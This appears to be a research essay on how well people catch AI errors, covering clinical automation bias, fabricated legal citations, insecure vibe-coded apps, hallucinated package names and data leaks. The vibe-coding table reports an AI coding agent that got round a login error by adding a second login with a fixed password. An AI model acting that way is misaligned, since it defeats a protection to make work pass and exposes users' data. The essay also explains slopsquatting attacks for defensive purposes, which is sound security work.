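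*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, also found little sign of wholesale copying. Some physicians saw patients who had first talked to a chatbot, which passed on its assessment. A program that tried to tell these physicians' clinical notes from those of other physicians did hardly better than chance, which is good evidence that they weren't pasting in the chatbot's conclusions. This comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they caught, because it didn't check the notes for accuracy.

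### How far experience protects

The clearest figures on experience come from an older experiment with images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. The last column divides the third by the second.

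| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 25% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 31% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 55% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost the same when the tool's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were misleading, the very experienced group got more than twice as many cases right as the inexperienced group, but still got most of them wrong. A hospital that judged its radiologists only when the tool was working would have missed this difference between the groups.

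As in the Pakistani trial, the experiment compared wrong advice with correct advice, so these figures don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. A tool that is wrong on 30% of images would also be unusually inaccurate. The experiment is best treated as dated evidence about the tool, but radiologists' habits may have changed less than the software has.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the blood vessels of the brain, in 20 scans. In some of the scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false marking. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at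 63% for very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the most experienced readers.

Neither experiment used a language model, which can generate a justification for a wrong answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such justifications matter by asking 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. An image classifier suggested an answer for each of the 12 images and was right on 10. Some people saw only its answer and confidence level, while others also read an explanation by GPT-4V, a 2023 model that can interpret images.

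When the classifier was wrong, its answer alone lowered people's accuracy by 14.6 points, and its answer with GPT-4V's explanation lowered it by 21.1. When it was right, the answer alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and the explained answer raised it by 13.4. This is a partial reply to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since the same wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy more when it came with a fluent argument. People still gained overall because the classifier was usually right. If the effects stayed the same at other error rates, the explained answers would lower accuracy overall once the classifier was wrong on more than about 39% of images.

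Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, on a harder task, and found that wrong suggestions hardly affected them. The physicians had to name a skin disease from a photograph alone, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article on the published version of the study (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), therefore overstates the protection expertise gives when it calls it a "firewall".

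The study's second piece of evidence has a similar flaw. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they never got an image right when the AI was wrong, and found more such people among 320 medical students than among the physicians. But a person can fail on those images without deferring. A physician who ignored the AI, and had the average 11.5% chance on each of two or three images, would miss them all about three times in four. The measure therefore mixes up trusting the tool with being bad at the task. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports for MIT that the most deferential users were the weakest without AI, a finding with the same problem. It may well be true, and the photograph experiment by Caplin and colleagues gives some reason to expect that weaker performers rely on help more, but the definition would produce much of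 the pattern anyway.

The evidence that expertise protects people from AI errors therefore comes mainly from the two imaging experiments. Experience can't be assigned at random, and veteran radiologists may differ from beginners in confidence or attitude to new software as well as in knowledge. The drug experiments also suggest that expertise has to apply to the particular error. A physician who has seen hundreds of small aneurysms can compare a false marking with those cases, but she has no such experience to draw on when the disease is invented.

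### AI literacy and confidence

A checker who knows when she lacks the knowledge to check an answer can ask for help, so it matters whether learning about the tools improves people's judgment of their own accuracy. Someone who has learned how language models fail may be quicker to doubt an answer she can't verify. But she may also think she now knows what to look for, and become more confident even though her work is no better.

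Among the professionals whom Ma and colleagues watched build a prediction model, those who trusted AI more were more confident in their notebooks, although the notebooks were no sounder. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, workers with AI training reported both more critical engagement and more careless use. This evidence is indirect, because trust and training are only loosely related to literacy, but neither result supports the assumption that people become more modest as they grow familiar with the tools.

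Subject knowledge looks more promising. Xu and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of each diagnosis. Among physicians working without AI, confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.08). With GPT-4V's explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. For the public, the explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy on images where the AI was wrong. Perhaps physicians can check an explanation against what they know and become less sure when it doesn't fit, while laypeople have only the explanation to go on. The physicians were still wrong most of the time without help, so this is evidence that they could better tell which answers to doubt, not that they could correct them.

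If that is right, a course on AI could teach people to ask whether an explanation fits the case, but they could answer only if they knew the subject. Someone without that knowledge needs an outside signal, such as a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Which competence raises the catch rate

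Domain expertise has the best evidence for helping people find errors. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced readers were right 26 percentage points more often than the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong. If a tool misjudged 50 of every 1,000 images and readers responded as they did in that experiment, an inexperienced radiologist would miss about 40 of those errors and a very experienced one about 27. That reduction is worthwhile, but the result is still far from safe. Errors would also be rarer in practice than in the experiment, which could make readers less watchful and increase both numbers.

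No such figure can be calculated for AI literacy from these trials. The physicians with 20 hours of training got perhaps half to three-fifths of the flawed cases right, but no untrained physicians faced the same errors. The physicians who caught only 25% to 35% of the errors in patient messages can't serve as the comparison group, because their task was different. Doctors are inclined to reason through a diagnostic case from the beginning, but to send a routine reply that is already written and nearly right.

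That contrast may explain catch rates better than either kind of knowledge does. The primary care physicians presumably knew enough medicine to answer their patients' messages themselves. Most of them still missed each error, and more expertise would have helped only if they had taken the time to apply it.

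## Checking citations: court cases and consultancy reports

Checking whether a court case exists is easier than checking a suggested diagnosis, which requires a physician to reason about the patient. A lawyer can search for the case in a minute or two with hardly any legal knowledge, yet lawyers still file briefs citing cases that don't exist. Judges describe these incidents in public rulings, so invented citations are the best-documented kind of unchecked output.

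### What the court records count

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of rulings from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material generated by AI. An opponent's accusation isn't enough for a case to be included, though Charlotin makes a few exceptions. Most entries involve invented cases, but others involve false quotations, misdescribed cases or law that a later court has overturned. Many of the courts issued only a warning.

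*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. On 12 October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, broke down the 1,492 American entries and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026.

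The growth may now have stopped. Robert gives worldwide totals of 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and Charlotin attributes the fall to better tools. But Charlotin often learns of rulings months after they appear. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at about 712 around the end of 2025, whereas the November figures imply about 940 rulings from before 2026. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way, so part of the decline may disappear.

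These numbers are not error rates, because calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI and how many false citations nobody noticed. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 American entries with 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023 and arrives at one in 41,000. Many of those lawsuits may not have involved AI, and the 955 entries include only errors that somebody caught and a judge wrote about. *The New Pro Se* (2026) estimates from writing style that AI helped to draft 13.9% of recent complaints by self-represented people in two large categories of federal lawsuit, excluding complaints written on standard forms.

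The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. Researchers could not find the titles of 4,046 of them, or about one in 24,000. The number of untraceable references per paper had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. Nobody has a comparable rate for court filings, so Charlotin's view that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts is a judgment about the number of known cases.

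### Which lawyers get caught

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers the 114 American cases in the database that involved lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the lawyers' 129 firms, half were lawyers working alone, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defendant's in 31%. The tool was named in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, but six involved tools from Westlaw and three from Lexis, the two main American legal databases.

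Small firms make up much of the American legal profession, so the 90% figure is less striking than it looks. Pfefferkorn did not compare it with the share of court filings that small firms produce. Small firms' errors may also be caught more often, since a large firm defending a company has staff who can look up every case the other side cites, and a lawyer working alone often doesn't.

Pfefferkorn still thinks workload matters. Lawyers in small practices told courts about heavy caseloads, illness and caring for relatives, and had few colleagues to help them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) also found lawyers who gave lack of time as their reason for not checking. The students in the study by Fan and colleagues needed five minutes to check each claim. At that rate, checking a brief with 30 citations would take two and a half hours.

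The penalties may not outweigh that cost. Vaquill found dollar figures in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, including any fees owed to the other side. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking the brief costs $750. If a $3,000 fine were her only risk, the check would be worth the money only if it cut her chance of being fined by at least 25 percentage points. But she also risks her reputation and her client's case, and some penalties are much larger. Mondaq's *Use Of AI-hallucinated Cases Results In $100K In Penalties* describes an Oregon lawsuit in which one side cited invented cases in three briefs, including one filed after its opponents had exposed the first two. The court imposed more than $100,000 in penalties and dismissed the lawsuit.

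### What the lawyers failed to know or do

The first well-known ruling was *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case of the six invented decisions. According to Charlotin, lawyers for a man suing an airline used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after doubts arose, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

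In 2023 a lawyer could plausibly say he didn't know a chatbot could invent a case, but judges have since become less willing to accept this. National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* describes a February 2026 ruling by a federal judge in Kansas on two briefs in a patent case. An experienced lawyer, using ChatGPT for legal work for the first time while under personal stress, had meant to check the citations but never did. The judge counted his ignorance of the risk against him, since courts had by then penalised several lawyers for the same thing. Four other lawyers had signed the briefs, and none had checked the cases either. Not knowing about hallucination may explain why the first lawyer trusted ChatGPT, but the others relied on him without knowing he had used it.

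In *Brooks v. Lowes*, a Louisiana case from May 2026, a lawyer had Claude write a brief and gave it to a law clerk, who found invented quotations. He told Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it, but it contained more inventions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reprints part of the ruling. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), sent him on a three-hour course about using AI in legal practice. The clerk's check had worked, but he treated the corrected text as if the clerk had checked that too. Any passage the tool rewrites needs to be checked again because it can contain new errors.

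The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* is the hardest to blame on a lack of AI literacy. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) describes the final ruling of 13 November 2026. The senior partner who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had taken several courses on AI ethics and led the firm's own training. He drafted and shortened arguments with an AI tool he was testing for the firm, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without looking up the cases himself. The brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed real cases.

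The partner filed a corrected brief the day after the other side pointed out the errors. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that he had only removed the quotation marks and had left in the false accounts of the cases. He had also insisted in a letter that the cases supported his arguments. He later accepted full responsibility, and the court fined him $2,500. It did not order more training because he had already had so much. It did not penalize the firm, which had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

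### Tools that search real cases

Companies that sell legal databases offer what looks like a technical solution. Their tools first search a collection of real rulings, then pass the results to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. This method is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, an early version of a study of these tools, quotes LexisNexis promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

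The published version of *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, gave false information in 17% to 33% of answers. The tools did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, but far worse than their advertising suggested. The search may find a ruling from the wrong state, or the model may present an argument the judge rejected as the judge's own view. In both cases the link leads to a real document, so the promise about linked citations can be true even when the answer is wrong.

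Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reports that LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate and that the researchers had not contacted it. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the figures with caution because the tools have changed since the tests in 2024. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with CoCounsel, a Westlaw tool. This suggests that the current version can still make errors, but one brief isn't enough to estimate how often.

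More recent tests differ on how often general chatbots invent sources. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented or had the wrong case name was about 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with 30 citations would contain about two such errors on average. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports an analysis of 20 models released up to late 2026, which found that the newest almost never cite academic sources that don't exist. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and academic references may be easier to get right than court cases. Models may also have improved during 2026, which could explain the difference and would be consistent with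 Charlotin's explanation for the falling number of cases.

Newer models also make checking harder in one respect. Liu and colleagues found that these models put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases. The typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with about 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. Lawyers are less likely to know the less famous cases already, so they have to look up more of them.

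### Four checks, in order of difficulty

A citation can be wrong in several ways, and each check leaves some of them undiscovered.

| Check | How to do it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look up the number and compare the name | Everything the brief says about the source |
| The quotation is accurate | Open the source and search for the exact words | The words may come from a dissent or describe a rejected argument |
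| The source supports the claim | Read the relevant part and enough around it to understand it | A later court may have changed the law |
| The source is still good law | Look up what later courts did with it | The brief may leave out a more important case |

The first check is whether the case exists, and American citations make this almost mechanical. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, and anyone can look it up in CourtListener, a free database. The case name has to match too. One model that Liu and colleagues tested gave this citation for a case about grand jury subpoenas, but that page is from *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Somebody who only confirmed that the number led to a case would have missed the error. A free database may also lack a real case, and people without a paid subscription can't always tell whether a case they can't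 find is invented or just missing from the database.

Searching for a case by name can also mislead, because judges name invented cases when they penalise lawyers for citing them. A user should open the case itself rather than rely on a search result that mentions it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Lexis is adding a notice to rulings that contain citations to invented cases.

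Checking a quotation takes a little longer but hardly any more knowledge. The user searches the ruling for a few distinctive words, then compares the whole sentence, since a model may change one or two words without changing the meaning. If the words aren't there, that is a reason to doubt the claim as well, so removing the quotation marks doesn't correct the error, as the Delaware partner found.

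The third check, whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, is the first that can require legal expertise. It doesn't always. In *An v. Archblock*, a 2025 case before the same Delaware judge, a man representing himself asked the court to make his opponents hand over documents. He cited a ruling to support his point about the court's discretion in such disputes, but the ruling was about whether to dismiss a lawsuit and did not involve evidence of this kind (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). A careful layperson could have noticed that. According to a law firm's summary of the case, he wrongly insisted that he had confirmed every citation (Morris James, 2025). He may have checked only that the cases existed, read them without understanding what they decided, or not checked at all.

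Other errors take more knowledge to detect. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a brief said that a particular set of rules could not support a claim for unfair dismissal. The altered version said that no private policy could support one under Kansas law. The case is real, the subject is the same, and most of the words match. To see the problem, a reader has to know how far a ruling about one set of rules extends to others, which law students spend years learning.

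To check whether a case is still good law, a lawyer can look it up in a legal database that flags later rulings criticising or overturning it. Finding the flag is easy, but interpreting it takes expertise, because a later court may have rejected one part of a ruling and left the relevant part alone. The flag also doesn't show whether the case supports the point it is cited for. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's flagging service, because nothing is wrong with the case itself.

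None of the four checks will find an omission, such as a leading decision the tool left out. Only someone who knows the field is likely to notice one.

Given these differences, a paralegal could do the first two checks for a whole brief, and the lawyer could spend her time on the third and fourth. In Delaware the partner delegated all of the work, and the judge held that he could not delegate the duty to make sure that somebody had reviewed the cases and that the cases supported his argument.

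### Consultancy reports

In court, an opponent has a reason to look up every citation and a judge has a duty to get the law right. Consultancy reports often have no reader with a similar reason to check them. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report to the government on an automated system for penalising people who receive unemployment benefits. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte later issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and repaid part of its fee of about A$440,000.

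Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, found the errors. He became suspicious because the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book outside her field. Anyone could have exposed the error by looking up the title, but nobody did so before publication. The government said that the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. That may be true, but it raises the question of what purpose the references served. If consultants add sources after reaching a conclusion, a false source doesn't change their argument, and they are unlikely to notice it.

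At least one firm besides Deloitte has had this problem. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported that a KPMG publication about AI contained many hallucinations. There is no public list of such incidents at consultancies, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how often they happen.

### The rules that now apply

American lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before language models. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, as far as she can tell after a reasonable inquiry. Many state courts have similar rules. An invented case isn't existing law, so citing one without checking can break the rule even if the lawyer meant no harm.

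In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on language-model tools. As Vaquill quotes it, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, and the lawyers who run a firm must set clear policies. This allows lighter checks where little is at stake, but courts are stricter about citations in filings. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* quotes a federal appeals court as saying that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". The court fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen false citations and misstatements. Lawyers may also need to check their opponents' citations, which UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* calls both a strategic necessity and a professional obligation.

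Some courts also make lawyers disclose their use of AI. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, expects these disclosures to become useless as AI spreads through ordinary office software, because lawyers would have to put one on everything. A promise that someone has checked the citations avoids this problem because it means the same thing whatever tool the lawyer used. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes such proposals. California's State Bar would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and a Texas proposal would require people who sign filings to vouch for their citations, quotations and accounts of what courts decided. The federal appeals court in New Orleans considered a certification rule for its region but decided against it.

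The certificate adds little for lawyers who already break their existing promise, and Pfefferkorn expects some to sign it and file false citations anyway. It might help people who have never thought about the risk, because they would read about it just before filing.

### Diligence or skill?

Many judges see these incidents as plain carelessness. "Just do your job and read the cases," Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on the American Bar Association's AI task force, told AFP in an article published in The Straits Times. The three rulings from 2026 largely support him. The Louisiana lawyer knew that his draft contained made-up material, the Delaware partner taught others about AI, and the lawyers who signed the Kansas briefs without checking them all knew how to look up a case. It is not obvious that more skill would have helped any of these lawyers, though more time might have.

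But Schlegel also told AFP that too many lawyers still don't understand the limits of the technology. A lawyer who believes that a tool can't invent a case will see less reason to spend two and a half hours checking, so ignorance can look like carelessness. The lawyer who wrote the Kansas briefs showed both. It is even less fair to call people who represent themselves careless. They account for 59% of the American entries, and many don't know that a chatbot can invent cases, can't afford a legal database, and would struggle to tell whether a real case supports their argument.

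The database also favours Schlegel's view because of how cases get into it. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives rough counts from July 2026 of 1,500 instances of invented case law, 750 of misrepresented cases and 500 of false quotations. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, however, models with web search misdescribed real sources far more often than they invented them. The tests used difficult research questions, and many people in the court cases probably used older tools without web search, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that courts catch invented cases much more often than misdescribed ones.

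The database of court cases includes only errors that someone caught, which would make carelessness look like a larger part of the problem than it is. Opponents and judges tend to find the errors that a quick search would reveal. They may all miss the error when a brief cites a real case for slightly more than it decided, and that error then never appears in the database. In February 2026, the appeals court in New Orleans said that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

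## Security and data errors by users working beyond their skill

Security flaws are harder to notice than invented court cases, which anyone can check by looking them up. Software with a security flaw usually still does everything its maker asked for. A physiotherapist can ask an agent to build an online booking form, then test it herself by booking an appointment. Her test shows that patients can use the form, but not whether strangers can read the patients' records, and she may not know that she needs to check this separately. She can build the form without a programmer, but she still needs some of a programmer's knowledge to judge whether it is safe.

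### Working software that anyone can open

*Vibe coding* means describing software in ordinary language and letting an agent write the code. The result is usually a website with a database behind it. The page in a visitor's browser requests records from the database, and *access controls* are the rules about who may read or change each record. An agent can build a page that shows each patient only her own bookings but leave the database without access controls. The page looks the same without them, but anyone who contacts the database directly can read every patient's bookings.

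Moltbook, a vibe-coded social network for AI agents, exposed user data in early 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*, the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules controlling who can access each row, but Moltbook's had none. Wiz could read 30,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for the agents' accounts. Wiz and the site's developer fixed the problem after several rounds of work.

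Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, measured how common such flaws are. They collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, two popular tools, and audited a random 200 of those that were live websites. Agents searched for flaws, and two of the researchers then checked each one by hand. Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one exploitable flaw and 64% had faulty access controls. The researchers rated two-thirds of the 1,186 flaws as high or critical severity.

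The study had no comparison group of websites written by people, so it can't show that agents write less secure sites than people do. Half of the applications collected took little more than a week to build, and some may be hobby projects that hold nothing valuable. The results also depend on what researchers count as a flaw. TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* mentions a scan of 1,645 Lovable applications that found critical flaws in only about one in ten.

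Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* describes a much larger scan, in which the German security firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used the same database service as Moltbook. In 24,664 of them, the database returned records without a login. Some of those records are probably meant to be public, such as a restaurant's menu, but email addresses were readable on 7,403 sites, and one company's database held more than 1,000 passport records.

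Deng and colleagues also traced how each flaw arose, using the code, its comments and the history of changes.

| How the flaw arose | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and user did not recognise what security required | 752 | The project's instructions told the agent to disguise a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher and publish it |
| The design suited a demonstration | 174 | An "encryption" function only rewrote login tokens in another format |
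| A protection did not reach the whole application | 110 | The agent added a check for new functions and left 11 older ones open |
| A repair weakened a protection | 100 | The agent got round a login error by adding a second login with a fixed password |
| Nobody finished a postponed task | 50 | The login page let people in without checking their password |

The largest group, 63% of the flaws, comes from missing knowledge, but a user without programming skills could have prevented some of the others. In the last example, the agent had left a comment in plain English that the password check still had to be added. Asking for a list of unfinished tasks before publishing might have revealed the missing check. The fixed password shows that asking an agent to remove an error message is risky, because the error may come from a working protection. The user should ask what the agent changed to remove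 the error.

The most useful thing to know is that each kind of record needs a rule about who may see it. The physiotherapist can create two test patients and check whether one can open the other's bookings. That would catch some faults but would have missed Moltbook's, because that site's database answered requests that none of its pages would make. For medical or payment data, she needs somebody who can review the database rules.

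Vendors tend to leave responsibility for security with the user. A Lovable spokesperson told Wired that how an app is configured is "ultimately the creator's responsibility", according to Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information*. Lovable offers a free security scan before publication, but the user decides whether to act on the results. TechRadar describes an application with a reversed access check that blocked logged-in users and admitted everyone else. The application exposed more than 18,000 users' records. Someone who can't read code may be unable to tell whether a warning about such a fault is serious.

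The vendor is in the best position to prevent most of these flaws because it can make every new database private until the user opens it. The user still has to decide which records to make public, but she can do that without reading any code. Because staff can now put an application into use without asking anyone, employers can require an expert review before it holds customers' data, although their reviewers may already have more code than they can read. Deng and colleagues found that prompts asking for software fit for real use, and agents set up with security in mind, reduced the number of flaws but did not eliminate them.

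### Do trained programmers notice?

People who can read code also miss security flaws. In the best-known early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks in which security mattered. All could search the web, and 33, chosen at random, could also use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, a forerunner of today's tools.

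People with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. When encrypting a message, 21% of them wrote a secure solution, compared with 43% of those without it. When adding a name to a database, 36% wrote code that let visitors insert their own commands, compared with 7% (one person) in the other group. Yet on every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their code was secure. One said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

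The statistical evidence for this well-known result is borderline. After adjustment for experience and training, the assistant's effect across all five tasks fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and none of the adjusted effects for single tasks remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Codex is also long out of date. The experiment's findings about skill have received less attention. Having taken no security class was associated with about as large a drop in security as having the assistant. On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 7% for people with it. The two groups hardly differed on another task, but the overall pattern suggests that knowing the subject makes people slower to accept suggestions.

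Newer tools write working code far more often than older ones, but that code is still often insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on tasks from real projects and found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the solutions that worked. A programmer who stops checking once the code works would accept all of these flawed solutions.

Programmers evidently overrate the security of their code even without an AI assistant. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had people write code for encrypted connections and for logging in through another service, some with AI and some without. Nobody's solution was fully secure on either task. The participants knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but most still said that they had solved the tasks securely. On the encryption task, only three people without AI and one person with it said that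 their code was insecure. These results cast doubt on the idea that AI causes the overconfidence, though an assistant does let programmers produce more security code.

### Package names that an attacker can claim

Programmers usually rely on *packages*, pieces of code that other people have published in public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. A single command installs a package and can run its publisher's code on the programmer's computer. When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation usually fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But almost anyone can register an unused name. If an attacker has published harmful code under the invented name, the installation succeeds and no error warns the programmer. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*.

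Models often repeat the package names they invent, so an attacker can find out in advance which names are worth registering. For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. The commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended and the open-source models 21.7%, for a total of 205,474 different names. The researchers then took 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Few of the invented names were simple misspellings of real ones, so looking for typing errors would not expose most of them.

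Different models also invent some of the same names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found 104 names that all five of the 2026 models it tested invented, so one registration could affect customers of several vendors. Of the 2,282 invented names it followed, 25 were registered within about six months. At least one contained malware, and researchers may have registered others to protect them. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had previously found and removed malware.

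If recent models invent about 4% of the packages they recommend, and somebody has registered 1% of those names, roughly one recommendation in 2,500 leads to a newly registered package, which may well be harmless. This estimate assumes that models suggest the registered names as often as other invented names. A programmer who installs a few packages a month is unlikely to encounter such a package, but a company with hundreds of agents installing packages every day might.

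In January 2026, Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, found instructions to install a nonexistent package called "react-codeshift" in 237 software projects. His report, *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, explains that a model had apparently combined the names of two real packages. The name first appeared in October 2025 in a batch of AI-written instruction files for agents, which other people copied without checking. Eriksen registered the name himself with an empty package before anyone could misuse it.

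Looking up the package name, as a lawyer would look up a case, doesn't reveal the problem, because the package exists once the attacker has registered it. The programmer also has to check who published it and when. The date is especially useful because a model can't have learned about a package that first appeared after its training text was collected. If a model without web search recommends a package first published last week, the programmer has good reason to be suspicious.

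Asking the model whether a package is real is less reliable. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested gave the right answer more than 75% of the time. If a better model were right 90% of the time on both real and invented names, and 50 of 1,000 names were invented, it would correctly flag 45 names as invented, wrongly flag 95 real ones, and miss five invented ones.

Vendors can reduce invented names by giving the model access to information about real packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that this cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. The starting rate was high because the eight included very small models. Several other methods made the problem worse.

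Employers can protect beginners better by letting staff and agents install only packages on an approved list than by advising them to be careful, because a list also protects people who don't know how to judge a package. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists crude and in need of constant upkeep, and programmers will sometimes have to wait for a package they need.

### Confidential data in unapproved tools

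A psychologist pastes her session notes into a free chatbot and gets an accurate summary, but she may have broken her duty of confidentiality by sending the notes to another company. Depending on the terms of service, the company may keep them, let staff read them or use them to train a model. The paid business version of the same chatbot may have different terms, so she can't judge whether the tool is safe for patient data by its brand alone.

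Users' text may also pass through a second company they have hardly thought about, an *aggregator* that offers several companies' models through one website. In August 2026, researchers found that one aggregator, 302.ai, had left 17.6 million files in online storage without a password. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, these included confidential business documents and more than 144,000 chat logs, some with names, birth dates and addresses. The files stayed open for about another month. It isn't known whether anyone else copied them, and the affected users could not have detected the exposure from the quality of the answers.

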